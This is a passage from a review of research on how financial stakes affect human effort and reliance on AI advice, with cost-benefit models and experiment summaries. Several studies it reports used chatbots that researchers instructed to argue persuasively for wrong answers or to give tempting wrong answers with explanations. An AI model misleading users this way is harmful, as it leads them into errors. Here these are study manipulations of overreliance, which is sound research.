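Economists have generally expected people to perform better when good performance earns more money, while psychologists have been more doubtful. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied payment. The most common result was no change in average performance, although higher pay often reduced the variation between people, probably because fewer answered carelessly. The review counted results instead of pooling the data, so it may have missed effects too small for individual studies to detect.

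Payment helped most where attention and persistence were enough to do well. In a study by Libby and Lipe, people read 28 procedures for preventing errors and fraud in a company. Those who earned money for each procedure they remembered worked about three minutes longer and recalled an average of 12.0, compared with 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. When people only had to recognise the procedures in a longer list, payment made little difference (16.3 compared with 15.8). Other tasks left little room for improvement. People who had to repeat four digits, adding 0 or 1 to each, showed more physical signs of effort when the reward was higher but were no more accurate, because they already got 88% right with a low reward.

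Camerer and Hogarth compare mental effort to labour, and knowledge and skill to capital. Someone looking for the cheapest route through a network can add up the cost of every route, which takes labour, or use a method for working backwards from the destination, which takes capital. More pay can get people to put in more effort within an hour, but it rarely gives them new skills in that time.

An experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in 1986, also in the review, resembles the use of AI advice. Participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which had graduated with honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Participants who earned 10 cents per right answer tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Higher stakes made these people rely less on the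 advice, as the effort explanation predicts, but their answers got worse because the formula was better than their own judgment. The difference was only three percentage points, and Camerer and Hogarth recommend repeating studies in which payment worsened performance. But they also report the same result from an experiment on predicting bond ratings.

### Very large payments

Most of these payments were small, so a critic could argue that people would avoid mistakes if enough money were involved. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different kind for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income of about $120. There were four kinds of problem:

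- *Intuition*: two questions with a tempting wrong answer, including the bat-and-ball problem with prices in Kenyan shillings.
- *Base rates*: for example, how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, when the disease is rare.
- *Card selection*: which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with an even number on one side is green on the other".
- *Anchoring*: estimating quantities after seeing an irrelevant number.

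The researchers used a more abstract and a more intuitive version of the base-rate and card problems. For every kind of problem, students facing the larger bonus took longer, by 39% on average. Their answers hardly improved:

| Problem | Extra time at $130 | Right at $1.30 | Change at $130, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | 35% | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −2.7 |
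| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | +7.5 |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 |
| Cards, intuitive | 28% | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the intuition problems was statistically significant. The irrelevant number influenced estimates about as much when the stakes were $130 as when they were $1.30. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%.

The base-rate problem shows why more time may not help. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. Only 8 of the 103 positive results are therefore correct, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, and someone who does not realise that they must count the false positives may think for ten minutes and still give an answer far above 8%. In the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast,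 a single addition shows that the tempting answer is wrong. Enke and colleagues suggest that high stakes made people rely less on their first intuition, but that solving the harder problems requires the right approach, which effort alone does not provide.

On the same kind of problem, people who spent an extra minute were only about one percentage point more likely to be right. If the extra minute caused that improvement, it was worth about 65 cents to students with a chance of $130, since only one of their two answers counted. That is good pay for someone who earns $120 a month, yet these students spent on average just 72 seconds longer on each question, and nobody used all the time available. They may have disliked the effort, doubted it would help or felt sure they were already right, and the researchers could not separate these reasons. Chaiken's principle fits the last reason, and average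 confidence on the card problems was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although only 14% of answers to the abstract version were right across all levels of pay.

### When high stakes make performance worse

Very large rewards may even worsen performance. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2005), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues offered 87 people in a rural Indian town up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees for each of six games of memory, puzzle-solving and physical skill. Average spending per person in rural India was about 495 rupees a month. Participants reached the highest performance level in 25.6% of games when they could earn 4 rupees, 22.2% at 40 rupees and 6.3% at 400.

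A second experiment with 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology separated mental from physical effort. In one task, students searched grids of numbers for two that added up to 10. In the other, they pressed two keys alternately as fast as they could. When the maximum reward rose from $30 to $300, they did better at pressing keys and worse at adding. They were evidently trying harder, so lack of motivation does not explain the worse adding. Ariely and colleagues mention possible causes including too much excitement, distraction by thoughts of the money and conscious attention to skills that work better automatically.

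It is unclear how common this effect is. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, gave 149 people in Denmark the same adding task and a set of anagrams. Paying 10 kroner (about €1.30) for each solution instead of 2 made no significant difference to performance or to the effort participants reported. Even the higher reward was far smaller than $300, so the result does not rule out harm from very large rewards. But the Nairobi students, with a month's income at stake, did not do significantly worse on any problem. *An experimental paradigm to manipulate physiological arousal using consecutive successes* describes the wider research on pressure and performance as inconsistent too. Rewards of a few cents, like those in many experiments on AI advice, are unlikely to cause such pressure, but a surgeon or a trader may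 feel it.

### Response caution

Studies of stakes often use response time as a measure of effort. One reason people take longer is that they want more evidence before they answer. Psychologists often model a decision as a process of collecting many small, unreliable clues. Some clues favor one answer and some favor the other, and the person responds when one answer is far enough ahead. *Response caution* is the size of the lead they require.

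Suppose someone is judging whether a hotel review is genuine and each clue has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. If they answer when one side is two clues ahead, they need about 4 clues on average and are right 69% of the time. If they wait for a lead of four, they need about 13 clues and are right 84% of the time. When each clue points to the right answer with probability *p* and the required lead is *k*, the chance of being right is

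1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

High stakes can raise response caution because people lose more by making a mistake, while each extra clue takes the same time and effort to gather. If the payment also depends on speed, people lose more by waiting too, and caution may not rise at all.

Extra caution improves accuracy only if the clues point to the right answer more than half the time. If they point to it exactly half the time, the person is right 50% of the time however long they wait. If they point to it only 40% of the time, raising the required lead from two to four lowers accuracy from 31% to 16%. A persuasive explanation of a wrong AI answer could have this effect by supplying one misleading clue after another. This could be why Johnson's participants took longer under higher stakes yet followed wrong advice more, though her experiment allows other explanations.

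Response time alone cannot show whether someone has become more cautious, because people also slow down when distracted or when they find the clues hard to read. Researchers can separate these causes by fitting the model to response times and errors together, since more caution with good clues makes people more accurate, while poorer clues usually make them less accurate.

### When more effort leads to better answers

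The results may differ because extra effort improves an answer only under certain conditions. People first need to notice that something may be wrong. High stakes can help by making them less willing to settle for their first thought, which may be why the Nairobi students improved on the intuition problems. But someone who is fully confident in an AI system's reply may still see no reason to question it.

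People also need the skill to do better. In an accounting study by Awasthi and Pratt, paying people for right answers cut the error rate from 44% to 21% among those who scored high on a test of perceptual ability. The others did not improve. Stanovich distinguishes between failing to notice an error and lacking the knowledge to correct it, and within a single session payment can help more with the first problem than the second.

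Finally, people need access to the information that the answer depends on. Laboratory experiments may underestimate the effect of stakes because they limit this access. Camerer and Hogarth point out that people outside the laboratory who have more to gain can take classes, practise or ask for advice. A laboratory participant who doubts an AI system's answer may be able to consult only what is on the screen.

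## Accepting, checking or ignoring advice as a choice about effort

People who have an AI system's answer can accept it, check it or ignore it. If they choose by weighing effort against accuracy, simple arithmetic gives a weaker prediction about the effect of high stakes than the effort explanation does. Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the prediction.

### A small model

Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time and accepting its answer takes no effort. Checking the answer takes effort that feels as bad as losing 10 cents, but lets the person correct half of the system's errors, which raises accuracy to 90%.

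The cost of an error is the whole difference between being right and being wrong. In the higher-pressure condition of Haduong and Smith's experiment, for instance, it was 50 + 80 cents, or $1.30. The average cost of each question, counting both errors and effort, is then:

| Cost of an error | Accept every answer | Check every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 10 cents | 15 cents |
| $1 | 20 cents | 20 cents |
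| $2 | 40 cents | 30 cents |
| $10 | $2.00 | $1.10 |

Checking pays once an error costs more than $1. In general, it pays when

cost of an error > cost of checking / (share of answers that are wrong × share of errors that checking corrects)

which here is 10 cents / (0.20 × 0.50) = $1.

Someone who starts checking still agrees with the system most of the time. Out of 100 answers, they accept the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so agreement falls only from 100% to 90%. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers they accept, falls from 100% to 50%. The model therefore predicts that high stakes will reduce blind acceptance, but not that people will reject AI advice altogether. A small experiment that measured only agreement could easily miss the change.

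Ignoring the system rarely makes sense in this model. A person who would be right 60% of the time alone would spend effort to become less accurate by ignoring it, whatever the stakes. Only someone more accurate than the system has a reason to ignore it. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time alone, with effort worth 30 cents. The expert should accept the system's answer if an error costs less than $1, check it between $1 and $4, and work alone above $4. Even when working alone, the expert would agree with the system on at least 75% of questions, because both would often be right.

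The formula also implies that people have less reason to check a more accurate system. If the system is right 95% of the time, an error has to cost $4 before checking is worthwhile, and at 99% it has to cost $20. The few errors it makes are then more likely to go unnoticed.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a fuller version for workers, who choose how thoroughly to check the AI's output and must redo the task if they find an error. A slight drop in a worker's efficiency can switch the best choice from doing the whole task by hand to handing all of it to the AI.

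A worker in this model can even have good reason to copy a system that is less accurate than they are. In the main example of Huang and colleagues, the worker is right 75% of the time and the system 65%, and the worker loses 14 units by being wrong. A worker who copies the system therefore loses an average of 1.4 more units to errors. A worker who is poor at checking should copy it whenever doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. If the worker's stakes doubled, that figure would rise to 2.8 units, so fewer workers would copy. The employer loses 26 units from each error, but this does not affect the worker's choice.

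Huang and colleagues also show how real records could supply the numbers, using one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. With the AI system's output, the clinician took about a third less time and got 15 cases (39.5%) completely right, compared with 17 (44.7%) alone. The difference in accuracy is too small to rule out chance, and the researchers present the analysis as an illustration, not a test.

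### When keeping one's own answer is easier

The prediction reverses if keeping one's own answer is the effortless option. Suppose a person's own answer has a 60% chance of being right. Considering the AI system's advice raises that chance to 80% but takes effort that the person values at 10 cents. Over 100 questions, considering the advice takes $10 worth of effort and prevents 20 errors, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than 50 cents. Higher stakes then make a cognitive miser rely on the AI system more.

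In the judge-advisor procedure, people have to decide what to do with advice, and they often stick to their first answer. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an average relative AI reliance of 0.31 for non-experts on an art task and 0.10 for professionals on a dermatology task. This means the dermatology participants corrected only about a tenth of their wrong first answers. They gave in to wrong advice about 15% of the time. They may have had good professional reasons to trust their own judgment, but they could have relied on the advice much more if higher stakes had made them consider it more carefully.

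Accepting a chatbot's reply is the easy option for someone who reads it before forming an answer. Higher stakes could therefore lower reliance among such readers and raise it among participants in an experiment, even if both groups are saving effort in the same way. We need to know which option took the least effort before we can count either result for or against the effort explanation.

### Checks that make answers worse

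The basic model assumes that checking never spoils a right answer. Now suppose that a person who checks still corrects half of the system's errors but also replaces 15% of its right answers with wrong ones. If the system gets 80 out of 100 answers right, the person corrects 10 and spoils 12, ending up with 78 right. Accepting everything would have left them with 80, so no stakes are high enough to justify checking.

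People who do not realise this may check more as the stakes rise and do worse as a result. Some of the participants Arkes, Dawes and Christensen paid may have made this mistake when they abandoned the 70% formula for predicting honours students. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also suggests that people can lose accuracy by using their own discretion. Its AI system was right 75% of the time, so people who always agreed with it would have responded appropriately in 75% of cases. The actual participants did so in 61.8% to 66.9% of cases, depending on how much supporting information they saw.

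### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this cost-benefit account. Previous researchers had mostly found that explaining AI advice did not reduce overreliance, and some had concluded that people cannot help overrelying. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those studies had taken about as much effort as doing the task.

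Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. The suggestion appeared with the maze, so accepting it was the easy option.

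| What the researchers changed | Size of maze | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger maze, no explanation | 10 × 10 to 25 × 25 | Rose |
| Added a highlighted path | 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Gave the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 | Rose |
| Turned the path blue after it crossed a wall | 50 × 50 | Fell to 0% |
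| Raised the bonus for each right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | 50 × 50 | Fell |

These results fit the model well. Participants overrelied more when finding the exit themselves was harder and less when an explanation made errors easier to spot. The blue path made checking almost effortless, and nobody who saw it followed wrong advice, although that condition had only 15 participants.

In a further experiment, the researchers adapted Westbrook and colleagues' method for pricing effort. Participants chose between working with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and working with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 19 more credits (worth just under two cents) when the explanation was a highlighted path than when it was written directions.

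The bonus experiment bears directly on stakes. A careful look at a highlighted path catches nearly every error, so with a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time, checking should be worthwhile when the time it takes is worth less than a fifth of the bonus. That threshold is 10 cents for the larger bonus and 0.2 cents for the smaller. At the study's usual rate of pay, $4 for 20 minutes, 10 cents buys 30 seconds of a participant's time and 0.2 cents buys about half a second, so it is unsurprising that people checked more for the 50-cent bonus.

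Each of the 114 participants in this experiment saw only about four wrong suggestions. Each also worked for both bonuses in turn. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge a sum of money by comparing it with other sums, so the effect might be weaker among people who see only one bonus. The fall in overreliance could reflect general wariness, but better judgment is more likely with mazes, because it is clear whether a path crosses a wall and a careful person has little reason to reject a right answer. Raising payments for other tasks in later experiments did not always reduce overreliance, as Johnson's results show.

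### Easy checks and good checks

Most real questions are harder to check than a maze with the route highlighted. Fok (2023) argues in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes this easy. For example, a list of the words that led an AI system to call a hotel review fake cannot show whether the guest ever stayed there.

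An explanation can also make checking easier but less effective. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three ways for people to verify AI-generated answers: with the full source document, with passages retrieved from it, or with an explanation written by a language model. People were faster with the passages or explanations than with the full document. But those who saw the explanations relied on the answers more and were worse at detecting wrong ones. In the model, suppose an explanation cuts the cost of checking from 10 cents to 4 cents but also cuts the share of errors that people correct from a half to a tenth. An error then has to cost $2 before checking is worthwhile, twice as much as without the explanation.

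People say they check more when more depends on the answer. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), participants gave the stakes as one reason for verifying a language model's output, and one mentioned university essays as a case where the answer has to be correct. Only 11% said they never verify. These are self-reports, however, and checking does not always help. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once during an experiment with a chatbot, but those who opened more sources other than the AI were no more accurate. Some used the chatbot to check its own answers. If high stakes lead to more checking of this kind, overreliance may hardly change.

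### Why difficulty is not the same as stakes

Important questions are often difficult, and difficulty and high stakes can have opposite effects on how much people rely on advice. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) describes three experiments with 1,500 participants who estimated how many people were in a photograph. After a first estimate, participants saw advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number.

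Participants relied more on advice when the photographs were harder. In the first experiment, the weight of advice was 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones in the simplest analysis, and 0.08 higher in the analysis with the most controls. In all three experiments, this increase was about 0.04 larger when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm. In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, and the reduction was larger when they thought it came from an algorithm.

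Participants thought longer about the hard photographs and relied more on advice because the task was more difficult, even though they stood to gain the same amount as on the easy ones. A researcher who treated the hard photographs as the high-stakes condition would wrongly conclude that high stakes increase reliance.

In the model, such a mistake can hide the effect of stakes, or even reverse it. Suppose that checking an easy answer costs 10 cents and checking a hard one costs 30 cents, with the other figures as before. Checking is then worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost more than $1 on the easy question or more than $3 on the hard one. If a wrong answer costs $1.50 on the easy question and $2.50 on the hard one, people should check the easy answer and accept the hard one. They would check less where more was at stake, even though raising the stakes of either question far enough would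 make them check it.

This confusion appears in the literature. Raees and Papangelis contrast high stakes with low using the example of an email to the boss and a tweet, which comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues. In the original, people should overrely less in both cases, with the email because a mistake would have serious consequences and with the tweet because its mood is easy to judge. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave difficulty out when they measure reliance, but they also group "easy or low-stakes" tasks together as suited to relying on AI.

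Difficulty does not always increase reliance either. Bogert and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which difficulty had no effect on people's preference for algorithmic advice, or reduced their reliance on it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which students' work contained less AI-generated text as the tasks demanded more complex thinking. This may be because people expect the AI system to make more mistakes on harder tasks too. If it is right only 60% of the time on the hard question in the example, checking is worthwhile when more than $1.50 is at stake, rather than $3.

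### Do people know the costs and the odds?

The model assumes that people know how much effort each option takes, how accurate the AI system is and how accurate they are themselves, but people can be badly wrong about each of these.

Effort is the easiest to observe, but people misjudge even that. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people simple tasks such as naming an Olympic medallist or adding 27 and 56. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier tasks it made them about 10 seconds slower, mostly because of the time spent writing or pasting in the question. Participants who were free to choose still used the chatbot for 38% of the easier tasks.

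Accepting advice is therefore nearly effortless only when the answer is already on the screen. If people have to ask for it, their choice depends on how much effort they expect to save, which they can greatly overestimate. Experience with the chatbot did not correct this overestimate. In Yu and colleagues' study, participants who had been required to use the chatbot for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%.

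Beliefs about accuracy matter even more in the model. Suppose someone thinks a system is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. They will see no point in checking until an error costs $4, although checking is worthwhile once an error costs $1. If $3 is at stake, they will accept the answer when they should check it, even though they weigh costs and benefits correctly given what they believe. Overconfidence in oneself has a similar effect when keeping one's own answer is the easy option. A person who is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 85% will not consider advice from a system that is right 80% of the time, however high the stakes.

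Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn how accurate an AI system is by using it. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. It always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others, until a last question on which it disagreed with every student. When students found out the right answer after each conversation, the chatbot with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so students had not learned whether to trust their chatbot.

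Feedback did not always protect them. In one experiment with feedback, students rated the chatbot with the bad record as often wrong (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7), yet it still persuaded 61% of them on the last question, which they had felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant might have less influence. But people often consult chatbots about things they cannot judge for themselves, and they rarely get prompt feedback in such cases.

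The students also judged their own accuracy poorly. When 90 of them tried the questions, they were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, but their average confidence was 64% on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, which makes overconfidence more likely than it would be on everyday questions.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people also overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A better signal of accuracy might help them choose which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a measure of uncertainty for each answer as a whole looked at outside sources more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

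People seem to act on their beliefs about accuracy, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and let them request suggestions from an AI system. People requested more help when they had more confidence in the system and less in themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each set of suggestions, and people who took the advice tended to leave that step out of their plans, even though the most complete plan for each event would win $10. In a second study, which randomly assigned people to see the suggestions or not, seeing them raised people's confidence in both the system and themselves.

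High stakes can correct mistaken beliefs about a model's abilities only if they lead people to look for evidence, and they make acting on those beliefs more harmful. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them, because people misjudge where the models will succeed.

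Even people who know how often an AI system is right do not always make the choice that the model predicts. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the system was right 85% of the time. Making them concerned about their image reduced how often they followed it by 4.5 percentage points, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. Saving effort cannot explain this, because following the system would have been easier and more accurate.

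## Experiments that raise the payment for a right answer

When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for solving mazes, people followed wrong advice less often. But a highlighted path through a maze makes the system's errors unusually easy to spot, and experiments with other tasks have had mixed results. In some, people with money at stake overruled wrong advice more often. In others, they took longer to answer but used the advice no better than before, or worse.

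### Asking for advice less and overruling it more

The largest set of experiments comes from Marcoccia and colleagues. Their 3,132 participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

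The first two experiments, Studies 1a and 1b, had no stakes. Participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in Study 1a and 44% in Study 1b, but those who could ask the model declined only 6% and 3%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests in Study 1a, so in all the later studies participants saw one of three answers the model had given earlier to the same question. The quality of the advice was therefore the same whether or not money was at stake.

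Studies 2, 3 and 4 compared people who gained or lost 10 cents per answer with people who had nothing to gain or lose. Study 3 added a reminder of the payment to every question, in case participants in Study 2 had forgotten about it. Study 4 kept the reminders but displayed the advice automatically, as search engines increasingly do. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without payment, then with it.

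| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How advice appeared | On request | On request | Automatically |
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | – |
| Right answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Right answers, without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| "I don't know", with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| "I don't know", without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |

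With money at stake, participants asked for advice 9% less often in Study 2 and 14% less often in Study 3. In all three studies, payment also raised the accuracy of people who had access to AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had not planned the accuracy comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely, but chance is unlikely to produce the same result in three separate samples of more than 400 people.

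People could have improved by asking for advice less often or by rejecting more of the advice they saw. In Study 3, the share of questions answered without advice was about 12 percentage points higher when money was at stake. If participants got those extra questions right 27% of the time, like people without AI, instead of 11%, their overall accuracy would have risen by only 2 percentage points, but it rose by 5.5. However, asking less could explain the whole improvement if they skipped the advice mainly when they knew the answer, which they may have done. Study 4 is more informative because nobody could avoid the advice. Accuracy still doubled, so some participants must have seen a wrong answer and rejected it.

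Participants with AI may also have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But participants without AI had the same reason to look things up, and payment did not improve their accuracy in Studies 3 and 4, although it raised their accuracy by about 6 points in Study 2.

Payment raised the accuracy of participants with AI from 7–11% to 14–17%, which recovered only about a third of the accuracy that people lost by having the advice. The accuracy without payment is about what one would expect if participants copied nearly every suggestion. Two of the 18 recorded suggestions appear to match answers that the researchers accepted, so copying all of them would give about 11% accuracy.

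People with money at stake would also have done better to decline more often. With 10 cents to gain and 10 cents to lose, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 3, people with access to AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, so they lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents. Access to free AI advice therefore lowered the average participant's earnings by more than 30 cents, nearly as much as the basic pay of 30 pence.

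Their confidence helps explain why they kept answering. Only Study 2 measured it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among people with AI, average confidence was 76 without payment and 74 with it, compared with 30 and 38 among people without AI. Someone who is 74% sure expects to gain about 5 cents by answering, and would expect to do better by declining only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 28 cents. Chaiken's sufficiency principle also predicts that higher stakes change little when people already feel sure enough.

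Marcoccia and colleagues expected payment to make people say "I don't know" more often, and expected AI advice to weaken that effect. The advice did not weaken it significantly in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 points among people without AI and by 6 points among people with it.

These experiments cannot separate better judgment from general wariness, because almost all of the advice was wrong. In the hotel review example, person B grew warier of all advice, while person C learned to tell good advice from bad. B would do as well as C on the film questions. Wariness would be less useful with a better model. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the vehicle question but often got the others right. Someone who routinely rejected those models' answers would usually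 have done better by copying them.

### Payment combined with feedback

Testing whether money improves judgment requires a mixture of right and wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), participants answered seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the experiment on payment, they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on six of the seven. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. The remaining puzzle, which came at a random point, showed how well people did on their own.

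The 450 participants took part online. One group received no bonus. People in the other group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | No bonus, no feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
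| Right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows include only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. People rejected wrong advice more than twice as often, and they also followed right advice slightly more often. They behaved like person C, not person B. But people chose when to consult the chatbot, so the two groups may have consulted it on different puzzles, which could account for part of the difference.

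Money may have contributed little to the improvement. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. Feedback can show people that the chatbot makes mistakes, if they copied its wrong answer, or that these are trick questions, if they gave the obvious answer themselves. Accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot rose by 22 percentage points, which suggests that people did learn they were facing trick questions. The Nairobi students improved by only 10 points on similar problems when their possible bonus rose from $1.30 to $130. Jones and colleagues also found that students learned whether to trust their chatbot only when they received feedback.

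Feedback on the chatbot's record cannot be the whole explanation, however. The chatbot was right at random, so people could not tell from its record which answers to reject. They had to judge each answer for themselves, and a short calculation is often enough to show that an answer to such a puzzle is wrong. With the bonus and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong copied its answer 57.9% of the time, replaced it with the right answer 37.1% of the time and gave a different wrong answer about 5% of the time. Nearly nine in ten rejections therefore led to the right answer, which suggests that these people had worked out the puzzle.

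Better puzzle-solving may account for much of the improvement. Payment and feedback raised accuracy by 12.5 points when the chatbot was right, 14.8 points when it was wrong and 21.8 points when there was no chatbot. If they had mainly improved people's use of advice, the gain should not have been largest on the puzzle without advice.

Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They think it involves more than saving effort, because a fluent and confident answer also makes people less likely to notice that it needs checking. People still followed wrong advice 58% of the time with a bonus, which could reflect this failure to notice, but a cognitive miser might do the same for 20 cents. Suppose that half of the chatbot's answers are wrong and that checking corrects 88% of the errors. Leaving the lottery aside, checking is then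 worth 0.5 × 0.88 × 20 = 8.8 cents per puzzle. At the $12 an hour that participants earned in the maze experiments, that pays for about 26 seconds, and many people need longer to solve one of these puzzles. A much larger bonus could show whether the remaining overreliance comes from saving effort or from failing to notice a problem.

### Longer thought without better reliance

In the experiment by Johnson, higher stakes made participants think longer but also overrely more on the AI. The 52 participants decided from images whether creatures built of blocks had a disease. A creature had the disease if it had at least two of the symptoms on a list. Participants first judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images in a different order with the AI system's diagnosis, which was right for 28 of the 40. In pilot studies, people had not noticed that the images were the same.

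When the advice was wrong, the median participant kept 42% of right first answers in the lower-stakes group and 33% in the higher-stakes group. When the advice was right, the median participant corrected 61% of wrong first answers with lower stakes and 67% with higher stakes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both suggest that people rely more on all advice, right or wrong, when stakes are higher, which is the opposite of what person B did.

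The evidence for an increase in overreliance is weak. The groups had only 24 and 28 people, and each person saw 12 wrong diagnoses. Johnson estimated the same effect size (r = 0.27) for overreliance by the older count and for relative self-reliance, but only the difference in overreliance was significant. In a sample of 52, an effect of that size is close to the threshold for significance, so a few different participants could have changed either result.

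It is also unclear how different the stakes seemed to participants. When asked how important the task was, both groups gave a median rating of 5 out of 5 (p = 0.69). The warning about a life-threatening disease and the larger bonus may have made little impression, or the scale may have hidden a difference, since at least half of the lower-stakes group gave the top rating and left the higher-stakes group little room to exceed it. The difference in decision time suggests that the higher stakes had some effect.

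The bonus may have rewarded something other than careful checking. Under the rules, participants earned the full amount if they reached a target accuracy, 75% in the lower-stakes group and 90% in the higher-stakes group, and less as they fell below it. If the bonus shrank evenly to nothing over the 15 percentage points (six images) below the target, each image in that range was worth 25p in the lower-stakes group and 75p in the higher-stakes group, and an image outside it was worth nothing. Someone who copied the system every time would have got 28 of the 40 images right, enough for £1 of the £1.50 bonus but none of the £4.50. The higher-stakes group therefore had good reason not to copy. However, Johnson ended up paying everyone £4.50, and participants may not have known how often the system was wrong. A person who doubts their own judgement and needs 36 right answers may see the system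 as the best hope of reaching the target.

Johnson similarly suggests that the images were complex enough to leave participants unsure of their own judgment, and that pressure may then have led them to defer to the system or share the responsibility with it.

Johnson also looked at whether people who took longer over a decision relied on the advice better. In the lower-stakes group, when the advice was wrong, the odds that a person kept a right answer were about three times as high if the decision took one standard deviation longer than average (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the higher-stakes group, the odds ratio was 3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99, so longer decisions were neither better nor worse. Johnson describes these participants as deferring to wrong advice more the longer they took, but the estimates support only the milder conclusion that extra time stopped helping. People also take longer over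 images they find difficult, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened if the same person had spent more time on the same image.

Haduong and Smith also found that people spent more time thinking but showed no clear improvement. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, they reported that people relied on AI advice more appropriately when they could lose money. In the 2025 version, with 302 participants, the researchers reject that hypothesis.

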